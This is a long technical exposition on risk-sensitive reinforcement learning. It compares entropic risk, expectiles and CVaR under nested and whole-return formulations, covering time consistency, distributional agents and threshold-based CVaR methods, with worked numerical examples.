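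Such a switch can also bring a large gain. *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) describes an endless series of lotteries, each with a prize of 7. Before each lottery, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and have a 20% chance. Any prize comes one step after the choice, and the next lottery comes one step after that. The example uses θ = 1 and γ = 0.95.

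In the first lottery, the agent does best to take the money. Its entropic value for an 80% chance of the discounted prize is 1.60, against 0.22 for a 20% chance, and the difference of 1.38 doesn't cover the 2 that separate paying 1 from receiving 1. By the fifth lottery, its effective θ has dropped to 0.66 and paying has become slightly better. The optimal policy takes the money four times and pays ever after:

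| Policy | Entropic value of the whole return at θ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Take the money four times, then always pay | 22.8 |
| Always pay | 21.4 |
| Always take the money | 15.6 |
| Always enter free | 15.5 |

The stationary recursion keeps θ at 1, so it repeats the first lottery's comparison every time and always takes the money. Its policy scores 15.6 on the whole-return objective, well below the 21.4 of another stationary policy. Giving up time-dependent policies therefore does not fully explain the mismatch.

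Stratton Jaquette stated in the 1970s that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy eventually becomes stationary. Bäuerle and colleagues could not reconstruct some steps of his proof and found that one inequality does not hold as he claimed, so they wrote a new proof. They first show that, for any discount factor, a single stationary policy is optimal for all sufficiently small θ. Since θγᵗ shrinks towards zero, it enters that range after finitely many steps, and the agent can then stop changing its policy. The result can fail if there are infinitely many states.

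An approximate solution makes the time-dependent part easier to manage. In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues compute policies that vary only during the first N periods and come within a chosen tolerance of the optimum. N grows with the logarithm of the inverse tolerance. With γ = 0.9, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance adds about 22 periods once the tolerance is small. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, the method needs the transition probabilities and a separate set of values for each level of risk aversion. But it approximately optimizes the exponential utility of the return, while the stationary recursion optimizes a different objective.

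A time-dependent policy creates another difficulty if the agent replans. An agent that keeps its original clock continues to use θγᵗ and follows its plan, but one that restarts the clock evaluates the remaining return at the full θ and may reject the plan. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) illustrates this with a traveller who chooses between two routes under a discount rate of 0.92 a year and reverses the choice merely because time has passed. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a three-state example in which the best plan takes an option with a mean reward of 1.4 at the first step, then switches permanently to one with a mean of 2.

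A designer can keep both the exact match and a stationary policy by replacing discounting with a random ending. If an episode continues after each step with probability γ, the expected undiscounted return equals the expected discounted return of the original problem. Exponential utility then applies without discounting, and θ stays constant. However, the objective now also penalizes the risk of an early end. For the running gamble between 9 and 0 at θ = 0.1, the entropic value falls from 3.52 to 3.35 because the agent faces a 45% chance of 10 instead of a 50% chance of 9. The values may also become infinite, as in any undiscounted problem.

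### An adversary who pays for each distortion

The expectile equals the lowest mean that an adversary can produce within a fixed limit on how much it distorts the probabilities. Entropic risk has a similar interpretation, except that the adversary pays a price instead of facing a limit. The price depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution q departs from another distribution p:

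KL(q, p) = Σ q log(q/p)

It is zero when the two are equal and infinite if q gives a positive probability to something p rules out. Noorani and colleagues use the classical result that entropic risk is the smallest value of

E_q(X) + (1/θ) KL(q, p)

over all distributions q. For the running gamble at θ = 0.1, the adversary lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 28.9%. This reduces the mean to 2.60, at a price of 0.92. The two add up to 3.52, the entropic value.

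Distortions count less against the adversary when θ is higher, and the adversary gains more from them when the stakes are high. The high stakes explain the large penalty in the safe-or-risky example, where the adversary raises the chance of the bad state from 1% to 99.6%. At κ = 0.5, the adversary for the expectile could not have raised it above 3%.

This interpretation also gives a lower bound on the mean return when the model is wrong. If a policy's whole return has entropic value V under the assumed probabilities, its mean return under the true probabilities is at least V minus 1/θ times the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the running gamble's true chance of winning is 40%. The divergence is 0.020, so at θ = 0.1 the guaranteed mean is 3.52 − 0.20 = 3.32, compared with an actual mean of 3.6.

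Over many steps, the whole-return objective and the stationary recursion penalize the adversary differently. For the whole return, the penalty is the divergence over complete trajectories, which equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so a distortion incurs the same penalty whenever it occurs. The damage it can do shrinks with γᵗ and eventually becomes too small to justify the penalty. Rosas and colleagues write the recursion with a separate penalty at every step. Unrolling this recursion discounts the penalties along with the rewards, so the penalty for a late distortion shrinks in proportion to the damage. The adversary therefore remains equally active over time, which keeps the agent equally cautious.

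This makes the recursion the better choice when the model may be slightly wrong at every step of an endless task. If the exponential utility is applied to the whole return, a constant error per step adds up to an infinite divergence, so the guarantee gives no useful bound. Under the recursion, a divergence of at most d at each step lowers the guaranteed mean return by no more than d/(θ(1−γ)), because later penalties are discounted.

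### Is the fixed point the expected utility of the return?

Thoppe and colleagues developed learning algorithms for the stationary recursion and proved that they converge. They also concluded that the fixed point is the expected exponential utility of the discounted return, and that the greedy policy is the best stationary policy for that objective. Bäuerle and colleagues' lotteries contradict the second conclusion, and a shorter example shows why it fails.

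For each state and action, let x(s, a) stand for the average of exp(−θ × return), so that a lower x is better. The update of Thoppe and colleagues replaces x(s, a) by

exp(−θr) E( (minₐ′ x(s′, a′))^γ )

They prove that it shrinks the largest difference between the logarithms of any two tables by the factor γ. Converting x into Q = −(1/θ) log x gives the stationary entropic recursion, which shrinks the largest difference between Q-values by the same factor. Each therefore has exactly one fixed point, and the same formula converts the first fixed point into the second.

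The difficulty is the order of averaging and raising to the power γ. For the discounted return, exp(−θG′) must be raised to the power γ for each possible future before averaging. The update instead averages over the futures after s′ and then raises the result to the power γ. When γ is below 1, the average of the powers is smaller than the power of the average unless all outcomes are the same, in which case the two are equal.

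Take a chain with γ = 0.5 and θ = 4. The agent moves from the start to a middle state with certainty. From there it moves with equal probability to a state that gives +1 or one that gives −1, and the episode ends. The final reward arrives two steps after the start, so it counts for 0.25 in present terms, and the average of exp(−θ × return) is

½(e⁻¹ + e¹) = cosh(1) ≈ 1.54

The recursion first computes the value at the middle state, where the reward is one step away and counts for 0.5. This gives cosh(2) ≈ 3.76. Because γ = 0.5, it then takes the square root to go back one more step, which gives 1.94. The entropic value of the start state is −0.108 when computed from the whole return and −0.166 when computed by the recursion, so the two objectives are different.

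The difference can change the decision. Suppose the agent can choose in the middle state between this gamble and a sure −0.5 received at the same time. The average of exp(−θ × return) under each option is then:

| Seen from | Gamble on +1 or −1 | Sure −0.5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, whole return | 1.54 | 1.65 | gamble |
| Start, stationary recursion | 1.94 | 1.65 | sure loss |
| Middle state, either method | 3.76 | 2.72 | sure loss |

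The greedy policy takes the sure loss, but the policy that always gambles in the middle state is also stationary and does better from the start state. No deterministic stationary policy is best from both states, so, contrary to the theorem, this example has no optimal stationary policy. The result does not depend on negative rewards. If we add 1 to each final reward, the choice is between an even chance of 2 or 0 and a sure 0.5, and every comparison stays the same.

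The proof is meant to show that the fixed point is both at least and at most the whole-return quantity. The "at least" half is correct. It applies the inequality about powers and averages once, then uses the fact that the update preserves order. The "at most" half uses the same inequality to move the power outside the average at successive steps, which produces an upper bound on the fixed point. Repeating this is then supposed to give the whole-return quantity, but that quantity has the powers inside the average, so the inequality puts it below the bound. In the chain, the bound after two steps is 2.29, which is above both the fixed point (1.94) and the whole-return quantity (1.54), so it doesn't show that the fixed point is at most the whole-return quantity.

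The safe-or-risky example could not have revealed the mistake. If the agent takes the risk once and then plays safe, only the first transition is random. The recursion therefore has no later randomness to average too early, and both calculations give −47.6.

The introduction by Thoppe and colleagues distinguishes Porteus's formulation from direct optimization of the discounted return, and notes that the latter can require time-varying policies, but the later theorem equates the two.

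Most of the work by Thoppe and colleagues does not depend on the faulty step. The recursion is a contraction with a unique fixed point, and their convergence proofs concern that fixed point, whatever it represents. The greedy policy also maximizes the nested entropic value. The algorithms are new, including one that separately tracks the average inside the logarithm, but they converge to the same values as the earlier truncated exponential transform of Shen and colleagues. A follow-up, *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), studies how the two algorithms behave after a finite number of updates.

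The correct half of the proof is also useful in practice, because it shows that for a risk-averse agent and any stationary policy, the nested value is never higher than the entropic risk of the whole discounted return. If a policy's nested value is −5, the entropic risk of its whole return is −5 or better, although another policy might do better by that measure.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) uses the nested value as its objective from the start, because this guarantees an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, whereas the whole-return version may lead to policies that are not consistent over time.

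## How does risk counted at each step differ from the risk of the whole return?

With the κ rule, nested risk and whole-return risk can differ even in undiscounted tasks, where the gap can be much larger than in the exponential examples.

Suppose an agent with κ = 0.5 faces 100 independent gambles in a row, each paying 0 or 10 with equal probability. The total has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 50. The agent values one gamble at 2.5. Adding a sure amount to a gamble raises its expectile by that amount, so each further gamble adds 2.5, and the nested value of the sequence is 250, five standard deviations below the mean. The total is 250 or less in fewer than 3 of every 10 million runs.

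The expectile of the whole return, with the same κ, is about 478. The return is close to normally distributed, and *Expectiles In Risk Averse Stochastic Programming and Dynamic Optimization* (Lakshmanan and Pichler, 2023) derives a series for the expectile of a normal distribution. At κ = 0.5, the first two terms of the series put the expectile 0.43 standard deviations below the mean, and an exact calculation gives 0.436.

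| Number of gambles | Mean total | Expectile of the whole return | Nested expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 15.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 500 | 478 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 49,782 | 25,000 |

The difference affects decisions. If a sure 4 is available in place of each gamble, the κ-learner takes it every time and ends with 400. An agent that applied the expectile to the whole return would prefer the 100 gambles, which total less than 400 in only about 1.8% of runs.

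### Why the deductions pile up

In a sum of independent gambles, wins offset losses, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of gambles. The whole-return deduction is roughly a fixed multiple of that standard deviation. The nested calculation ignores this offsetting because, when the agent evaluates one gamble, it has already replaced everything that follows with a single risk-adjusted number. It deducts 2.5 for each gamble as if there were no others, so the total deduction grows in proportion to the number of steps.

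At κ = 0.5, the adversary from the earlier section on expectiles can distort each step by weighting a loss three times as heavily as a win. These weights multiply across steps, so a run of 100 losses can count 3¹⁰⁰ times as heavily as a run of 100 wins. An adversary who instead distorts the distribution of the whole return can weight one run at most three times as heavily as another.

The stepwise adversary can reproduce any weighting available to the whole-return adversary. If no complete run has more than three times the weight of another, the average weights after each possible first step also differ by at most a factor of three, and so do the relative weights of the continuations after any given first step. For κ between 0 and 1, the nested expectile is therefore never higher than the expectile of the whole return.

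Discounting limits the pile-up but does not remove it. In an endless task where each reward has independent Gaussian noise, the nested deduction is larger than the whole-return deduction by a factor of

√((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))

This factor is about 4.4 at γ = 0.9 and 14 at γ = 0.99. For the exponential transform, the factor was 1 + γ, which is always below 2.

### A shorter time step makes the agent more cautious

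The number of steps is often an engineering choice, such as how many times per second a controller acts. Suppose a task returns 500 on average with a standard deviation of 50, and the randomness comes from small independent Gaussian disturbances spread evenly over its duration. If the agent treats the whole task as one step, its value at κ = 0.5 is 478. If the designer divides the task into 100 steps, each step has a standard deviation of 5 and a deduction of 2.18, and the value falls to 282. With 10,000 steps, each deduction is 0.218, but they total about 2,180. The value is then about −1,680, so the agent would accept a sure loss of 1,000 to avoid a task that almost never returns less than 300.

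In general, dividing the step length by 100 multiplies the number of steps by 100 and divides each deduction by 10, so the total deduction grows tenfold. The total grows without bound as the steps shrink.

A designer can correct for this by making κ smaller when the steps are shorter. Lakshmanan and Pichler make the equivalent of κ proportional to the square root of the step length. Each deduction is then proportional to the step length, and the total approaches a finite limit. In the example, moving from 100 steps to 10,000 would require lowering κ from 0.5 to 0.05. The total deduction would then be about 200, close to the 218 for 100 steps. Stadje's *Extending dynamic convex risk measures from discrete time to continuous time* likewise obtains a large class of continuous-time measures as limits of nested ones, after suitably rescaling the one-period measures.

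After rescaling, the nested deduction no longer depends on step length, but it still grows in proportion to the duration of the task. Making a task last four times as long quadruples the nested deduction but only doubles the whole-return deduction.

### When the agent learns the outcome

Nested risk also depends on how an outcome is revealed. Consider a 1/4 chance of winning 10, again with κ = 0.5 and no discounting. If a single draw decides the outcome, the rule multiplies the odds of winning by 1/3, from 1:3 to 1:9. The agent treats the chance of winning as 10% and values the gamble at 1.

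Now suppose the agent must win two successive fair coin flips to get the prize. It treats each flip as having a 25% chance of success, so it treats the chance of winning both as 1/16 and values the gamble at 0.625. The return has the same distribution as before, and the agent has no decision to make between the flips.

Such an agent can choose a worse gamble. It values two coin flips for a prize of 15 at 0.94, so it prefers the single draw for 10, which has the same chance of winning. A designer can also change the agent's preferences without changing any payoff, by adding an intermediate state in which the agent sees the result of the first flip.

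In 1978, the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed a theory of agents that may prefer to learn the result of a lottery early or late, even if they can't act on the news. The undiscounted κ rule gives a single draw a value of 1 whether it happens at the first step or the second, but a lower value if the result is revealed in stages. The discounted exponential recursion gives a higher value to early news. In the previous section's chain with a final reward of +1 or −1, the value would rise from −0.166 to −0.108 if the agent learned the result one step sooner.

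Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, defend this kind of sensitivity. They argue that a risk that unfolds over time consists of both the payoff's distribution and the way information about the payoff arrives. They prove that, under technical conditions, the time-consistent measures that depend only on these two things are exactly those made by nesting one-step measures that depend only on the distribution of the next step's value. The nested expectile with κ between 0 and 1 is one such measure.

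Counting risk at each step is reasonable when interim valuations have consequences, for example when a trader must post collateral after bad news. It is harder to defend when the agent's designer cares only about the final total.

### The case for nesting

An agent that evaluates its whole remaining return can abandon its own plans. Before the 100 gambles, an agent that uses the whole-return expectile values taking all of them at about 478 and replacing the last with a sure 4 at about 477, so it plans to take every gamble. If it reaches the last gamble and evaluates only what remains, it values the gamble at 2.5 and takes the 4.

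Time consistency rules out such reversals. If two plans bring the same reward now, and a time-consistent agent will rank the first at least as high as the second in every state that may follow, then it also ranks the first at least as high now. Nested measures are time-consistent because the current value depends on the future only through the values at the next step, and raising those values never lowers the current one.

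Conversely, any time-consistent measure must have the nested form if it assigns zero risk to a stream of zeros, never assigns lower risk to higher costs, and adds a known present cost directly to the total. In *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning*, Ruszczyński and Yang (2023) restate this result from Ruszczyński's earlier work.

Nesting also allows an agent to compute the best policy by working backwards. Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) introduces "Markov risk measures" and derives Bellman equations for problems with a fixed number of steps and for endless discounted ones. When the one-step measures are coherent, as expectiles are for κ ≥ 0, the policy that solves the discounted equation needs only the current state. Ruszczyński and Yang note that this policy is the best among all policies, including those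 that use the full history. If the designer wants to optimize the nested expectile, a κ-learner therefore loses nothing by ignoring the past.

### Fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three ways to use CVaR in problems with several decisions. At every state, a fixed agent applies CVaR to the whole remaining return, always with the same α. A precommitted agent applies it once, to the return from the start, and sticks to the resulting plan. A nested agent applies it step by step.

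Their first example uses α = 0.1. The agent can accept a sure loss of 4 or try a route that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. There, the agent can take 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1. At the start, the worst 10% of the route's outcomes are those that reach the second choice, so CVaR equals the mean result there. The gamble has a mean of 0.7, so it is a better plan than taking the 0. On arrival, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes is the loss of 2, so a fixed agent changes its mind and takes the 0. A precommitted agent gambles as planned, which is equivalent to raising its α from 0.1 to 1 when it reaches the second choice.

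The nested agent also takes the 0, but it planned to do so from the start, so its plan is consistent. That plan has a whole-return CVaR of 0, compared with 0.7 for the precommitted plan.

Gagne and Dayan then add a loss of 5 that follows a sequence of three 10% events after the second choice. From the start, the chance of this loss is 1 in 10,000. The nested agent values each state by the worst 10% of what comes next, so the full −5 carries back to the start, and the agent accepts the sure loss of 4 to avoid it. The same outcome contributes only −0.005 to the CVaR of the whole return.

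The κ rule also inflates such dangers, although less severely. At κ = 0.5 it treats each 10% event as a 25% event, so it gives four in a row a chance of 0.39% instead of 0.01%. The rule can exaggerate the chance of a disaster by at most a factor of three at each step, but over these four steps the exaggeration compounds to a factor of 39.

In a second test, the agent moves through a grid above a lava pit. Leaving on the right pays 3, leaving on the left costs 2 and falling into the lava costs 15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the three agents behave differently:

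- The nested agent leaves on the left from the start.
- The fixed agent heads for the goal but turns back if it slips to a lower row.
- The precommitted agent heads for the goal from everywhere, even from the row next to the lava. If it had started in that row with the same α, it would have headed left.

Precommitment can therefore require an agent to take risks it would refuse if it were choosing afresh. At much higher or lower values of α, the three agents behave more alike. They agree exactly at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean, and in the limit as α approaches 0, where CVaR is the worst case.

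### Is nesting always more cautious?

A companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), examines how values change as a task gets longer. Each stage of its example task pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.15, one stage has a CVaR of −0.33. With four stages, the nested value is −1.33, while the CVaR of the total is +1.25. With 100 stages, the nested value is about −33 and the CVaR of the total is about +70. A nested agent would refuse a long series of bets that is almost certain to leave it ahead. Gagne and Dayan suggest that some people's extreme caution may come from breaking a problem into many small steps, and that encouraging them to consider the whole might reduce it, but they leave this to future experiments.

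In another of their examples, which they use to make a different point, the result is reversed and the nested agent is the less cautious one. An agent receives a reward of 1 if it survives a number of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the episode. Nested CVaR at α = 0.1 treats each 5% hazard as a 50% hazard, so the value halves with every step, as if the agent discounted the future more steeply. Over two steps, the nested value is 0.25. The whole-return CVaR is only 0.025, because the true chance of failing within two steps is 9.75%, which fills almost all of the worst 10% of runs.

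The argument that ruled this out for expectiles fails for CVaR, because CVaR limits how much an adversary can magnify a probability rather than the ratio between the weights of different outcomes. The whole-return adversary can magnify the 9.75% chance of failure tenfold, to 97.5%. The nested adversary can raise each step's hazard to 50%, which brings the total chance to only 75%.

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian point out in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* that applying a risk measure at each step can either overstate or understate risk relative to applying it once. They also report that managers they spoke to felt nested measures could be "overly conservative" because the risks compound. Another objection was that nested measures are hard to interpret. A whole-return CVaR of 70 at α = 0.15 means that the worst 15% of runs average 70, but a nested CVaR of −33 has no comparable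 description in terms of complete runs. This makes it hard to choose α from data or stated preferences. Iancu and colleagues also prove that computing how far a nested measure can depart from a whole-return one is NP-hard in general.

### Which measures avoid the conflict?

*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) shows that entropic risk and its limiting cases, the mean and the worst case, are the only risk measures that are time consistent and depend only on the distribution of the final payoff.

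The theorem assumes that a certain payoff of zero has a value of zero, that improving a payoff never lowers its value, and that adding a certain amount to a payoff raises its value by exactly that amount. It also assumes "relevance", which means that a payoff that might be a loss and cannot be a gain must have a negative value. Fresh continuous randomness must be available at every step, so that any distribution of outcomes can arise there. The theorem does not assume risk aversion, so risk-seeking entropic measures also qualify. The best-case measure does not, because it gives a value of zero to a payoff that may be either zero or a loss.

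Kupper and Schachermayer's proof uses an infinite sequence of dates, but Beiglböck and colleagues show that two periods are enough. The conflict is therefore not peculiar to long tasks, and the two coin flips already reveal it:

| Measure | 1/4 chance of 10, one draw | Same chance, two flips | 100 fair gambles, whole return | 100 fair gambles, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 500 | 500 |
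| Entropic risk, θ = 0.1 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 380 | 380 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expectile, κ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 478 | 250 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 0.625 | 1.41 | 483 | 375 |

With CVaR at α = 0.8, nesting gives the two flips a higher value than applying CVaR to the whole return, but gives the 100 gambles a lower one, so whether nesting raises or lowers the value depends on the task.

A second theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer drops the condition about sure amounts and requires strict monotonicity and continuity. Every certainty equivalent with a continuous, strictly increasing utility function then qualifies, including the square-root one. But the payoff in this theorem is the final total, so an agent with square-root utility must still track its past rewards.

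Discounting limits this exception further. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) gives a constant risk-aversion parameter as the condition for entropic risk to be time consistent. As the previous section showed, the discounted exponential transform does not keep this parameter constant in present-value terms, so the values it produces depend on when information arrives.

Entropic risk makes the two calculations agree, but it does not make the agent less cautious over many gambles. The amount deducted from the whole return for risk also grows in proportion to the number of independent gambles, because an agent with exponential utility becomes more averse to risk as the total stakes rise. At θ = 0.1, the agent values 10,000 gambles, each with an equal chance of paying 0 or 10, at about 38,000 in total, which is 24 standard deviations below the mean.

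## Can an agent act on the tail of a learned return distribution instead?

The rules so far summarize the future of each state in one number. That isn't enough to compute the CVaR of the whole return, which depends on how the outcomes after one next state rank against the outcomes after another. Distributional reinforcement learning stores the full distribution of the return for every state and action. An agent could then pick the action whose distribution has the best lower tail. This method is popular and easy to program, but in general it maximizes neither whole-return CVaR nor nested CVaR.

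### How an agent learns a distribution

Let Z(s, a) be the random return after the agent takes action a in state s. It satisfies a Bellman equation in which both sides are distributions rather than numbers:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′)

For a fixed policy, replacing each stored distribution by the right-hand side is a contraction in the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which outcomes must move to turn one distribution into another. Each round multiplies this distance by at most γ, so the stored distributions approach the true ones.

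Many agents store a distribution as a list of quantiles. To update the quantile at level τ, the agent samples one of the next state's stored quantiles, discounts it and adds the reward to get a target. It moves its estimate up by ητ if the target is higher and down by η(1 − τ) if the target is lower. This error transform depends only on the sign of the error. The estimate stops moving on average when a fraction τ of the targets lies below it. If the returns 0, 6, 6 and 20 are equally likely, the quantiles at levels 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 settle at those four numbers. The average of the lower two is 3, which is the CVaR at α = 0.5.

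Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes a quantile level τ as input and outputs the quantile of the return at that level. Averaging its outputs over levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the mean return, and drawing the levels uniformly between 0 and α instead gives CVaR. Their risk-averse agent chooses the action with the highest CVaR in each state, both when it acts and when it computes learning targets.

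The stored numbers can differ from the true quantiles because the loss in this method is quadratic for small errors, and in that range the method learns expectiles. For example, if a gamble returns 0 or 1 with equal probability and the quadratic range covers errors up to 1, the average of the stored numbers over levels below 0.5 is 0.25, but the true CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. The examples below assume that the agent has learned every distribution exactly.

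### Why the greedy choice optimizes neither kind of risk

Suppose an agent first earns 0 or 10 on a fair coin flip, then chooses between a sure 4 and a second fair flip for 0 or 10, with no discounting and α = 0.5. At the second step, the sure 4 has a CVaR of 4 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the greedy agent takes the 4. Its total is then 4 or 14, and the CVaR of the whole return is 4. If it always gambled, its total would be 0, 10, 10 or 20 with equal probability, and the CVaR would be 5. The agent chooses the worse policy because it evaluates the second gamble separately from the first.

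The greedy agent maximizes nested CVaR in this example, but not in general. Suppose an agent can take a sure 2 or follow a path with two coin flips and no further decisions. One result of the first flip leads to a total of 0 or 6, and the other leads to a total of 6 or 20. The path's return has a CVaR of 3, so the greedy agent follows the path. The nested calculation first reduces the two branches to 0 and 6, then keeps the worse one, which gives 0, so an agent that maximized nested CVaR would take the sure 2.

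The greedy agent's problem is that it mixes two criteria. It chooses each action by the CVaR of the remaining return, as a nested agent would, but it passes the full distribution back to earlier states, whereas a nested agent would pass back only the CVaR.

Both failures can occur in one problem. Let the agent choose at the start between a sure 4 and the coin flip between 0 and 10. After the flip, it chooses between a small gamble that pays 3 or 6 and a large one that pays 0 or 10, again with equal probabilities:

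| Policy | Whole-return CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flip, then take the small gamble | 4.5 | 3 |
| Flip, then take the large gamble | 5 | 0 |

The greedy agent follows the middle policy, which is best by neither measure.

Dabney and colleagues left open whether their method converges to a fixed point in terms of the chosen risk measure. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, used examples of this kind to prove that the greedy update does not, in general, reach either CVaR optimum, even when the optimal policy depends only on the current state. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, use the greedy update and concede that a stationary policy can be suboptimal for CVaR, but add that such policies typically still do well. This defence does not cover the first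 example, where always gambling is a stationary policy and the greedy agent fails to find it.

The method remains in use. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates the CVaR of costs by sampling the upper quantiles, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still states that sampling quantiles non-uniformly yields policies that maximize the corresponding risk measure. Théate and Ernst are more careful in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agent greedily maximizes a weighted average of the mean and a tail measure, and they acknowledge that this is not equivalent to their stated goal of a high mean return with a limited probability of a very low return.

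### A threshold and a running record

A sound method starts from another formula for CVaR, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR(X) = max over b of ( b − (1/α) E[(b − X)⁺] )

Here b is a threshold and (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall below it. The α-quantile of X is always an optimal threshold. For the policy that always gambles in the first example, b = 10 gives a mean shortfall of 2.5, so the CVaR is 10 − 2 × 2.5 = 5.

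To find the policy with the highest CVaR, the agent has to maximize over both policies and thresholds, in either order. If it fixes the threshold b first, it then has to minimize the expected shortfall, which is the same as maximizing the mean of the return capped at b. This is an ordinary expected value, so the agent can again work backwards with averages, provided it keeps track of how much of the threshold is left. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that adding this one number to the state is enough. After a reward r, the remaining threshold changes from b to (b − r)/γ.

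Ordinary TD learning can solve this inner problem. Without discounting, each reward counts only until the total reaches b. With b = 10 in the first example, a win on the first flip uses up the whole threshold, so nothing after it counts. After a loss, the sure 4 counts for 4 and the gamble counts for 5 on average, so the agent gambles. Other thresholds lead to other policies:

| Threshold b | Choice after a loss | Choice after a win | Expected shortfall | b − 2 × shortfall |
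|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | sure 4 | either | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | either | either | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | gamble | either | 2.5 | 5 |
| 14 | gamble | sure 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 20 | gamble | gamble | 10 | 0 |

The best value is 5, the highest whole-return CVaR that any policy achieves here.

Keeping a running total of past reward would not fix the greedy method by itself. Past reward raises the CVaR of every option equally, so an agent that adds the 10 it has already earned compares 14 with 10 instead of 4 with 0, and still takes the sure option. The agent also needs the threshold to determine which outcomes matter for the whole return.

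### The search for the threshold can get stuck

In the table, the value stays at 4 as b rises from 4 to 8 and then increases to 5, so a local search over thresholds can stop too early.

In the method of Bäuerle and Ott, as Lim and Malik describe it, the agent finds the best policy for a given threshold, sets the threshold to the α-quantile of that policy's return, and repeats. A round can't lower the CVaR, but it may not raise it even when a better policy exists. If the agent starts with b = 4, it takes the sure 4 after a loss, so half of its returns are 4 and the rest are at least 10. At α = 0.5, the threshold stays at 4 if the agent uses the lowest median, though choosing a different median would let it escape. At α = 0.45, the only quantile is 4, so the agent stays at a CVaR of 4, while always gambling would give 4.44.

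Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, can have the same problem. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) prove in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* that their method for whole-return CVaR reaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no first-order improvement. In the first example at α = 0.45, an agent that gambles less than 20% of the time can raise its CVaR slightly by gambling less, so following the gradient leads to the always-safe policy. Above 20%, the gradient points towards always gambling.

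A grid search over b avoids the trap. Lowering b reduces the value by at most the same amount, so a grid of thresholds spaced 0.1 apart comes within 0.1 of the best CVaR if the agent solves the inner problem exactly and the grid's range includes the best threshold. The agent doesn't need to retrain for each starting threshold, because one set of values on the augmented state covers them all.

### Can the agent store less?

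Lim and Malik tried to keep the benefit of a threshold without the larger table. Their agent tracks the remaining threshold during an episode and uses it to choose actions, but stores only one return distribution for each original state and action. The theory assumes that exactly one policy is CVaR-optimal and that this policy depends only on the original state. Under a further condition on the thresholds that can arise, the policy's return distributions are a fixed point of their update. It is still unknown whether learning converges to that fixed point.

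Uniqueness is a demanding assumption for CVaR, which is unaffected by improvements above the threshold. In the first example, always gambling ties with gambling only after a loss. The agent also takes its starting threshold from the distribution it has learned, so it can get stuck as described above. If it has learned that its totals are 4 and 14, it starts with a threshold of 4 at α = 0.45 and keeps its current policy. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) also criticizes the lack of a convergence result and proposes an alternative, Trajectory Q-Learning, which it describes as convergent and suitable for all kinds of risk measures.

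The modified agent did better than the greedy one in Lim and Malik's experiments. In one, the agent chose three times in a row between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. For α between about 0.65 and 0.8, the best stationary policy always takes the more variable reward, because the three random rewards partly offset each other. The greedy agent takes the less variable one in the last state, where only one reward remains. The modified agent had a higher CVaR than the greedy agent at every level tested.

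Lim and Malik also trained agents to decide when to exercise stock options for ten large American companies. On prices from 2016 to 2019, which were held out from training, the modified agent again had the higher CVaR, especially at low α. In the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and 30 million training steps, the greedy agent had a lower mean return and a lower CVaR than a risk-neutral agent. The modified agent's returns varied less, and its CVaR was better overall. This comparison used only three training runs per method, and Lim and Malik caution that longer training might change the outcome.

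### When the agent never learns from success

A greedy CVaR agent can perform poorly for reasons other than the mismatch in its objective. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) tests several methods in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. A short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. This path has a higher mean return than a longer path that avoids the zone, but a lower CVaR at α = 0.05.

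| Method | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral distributional agent | 3 | −73 |
| Distributional agent, greedy CVaR only when acting after training | −32 | −39 |
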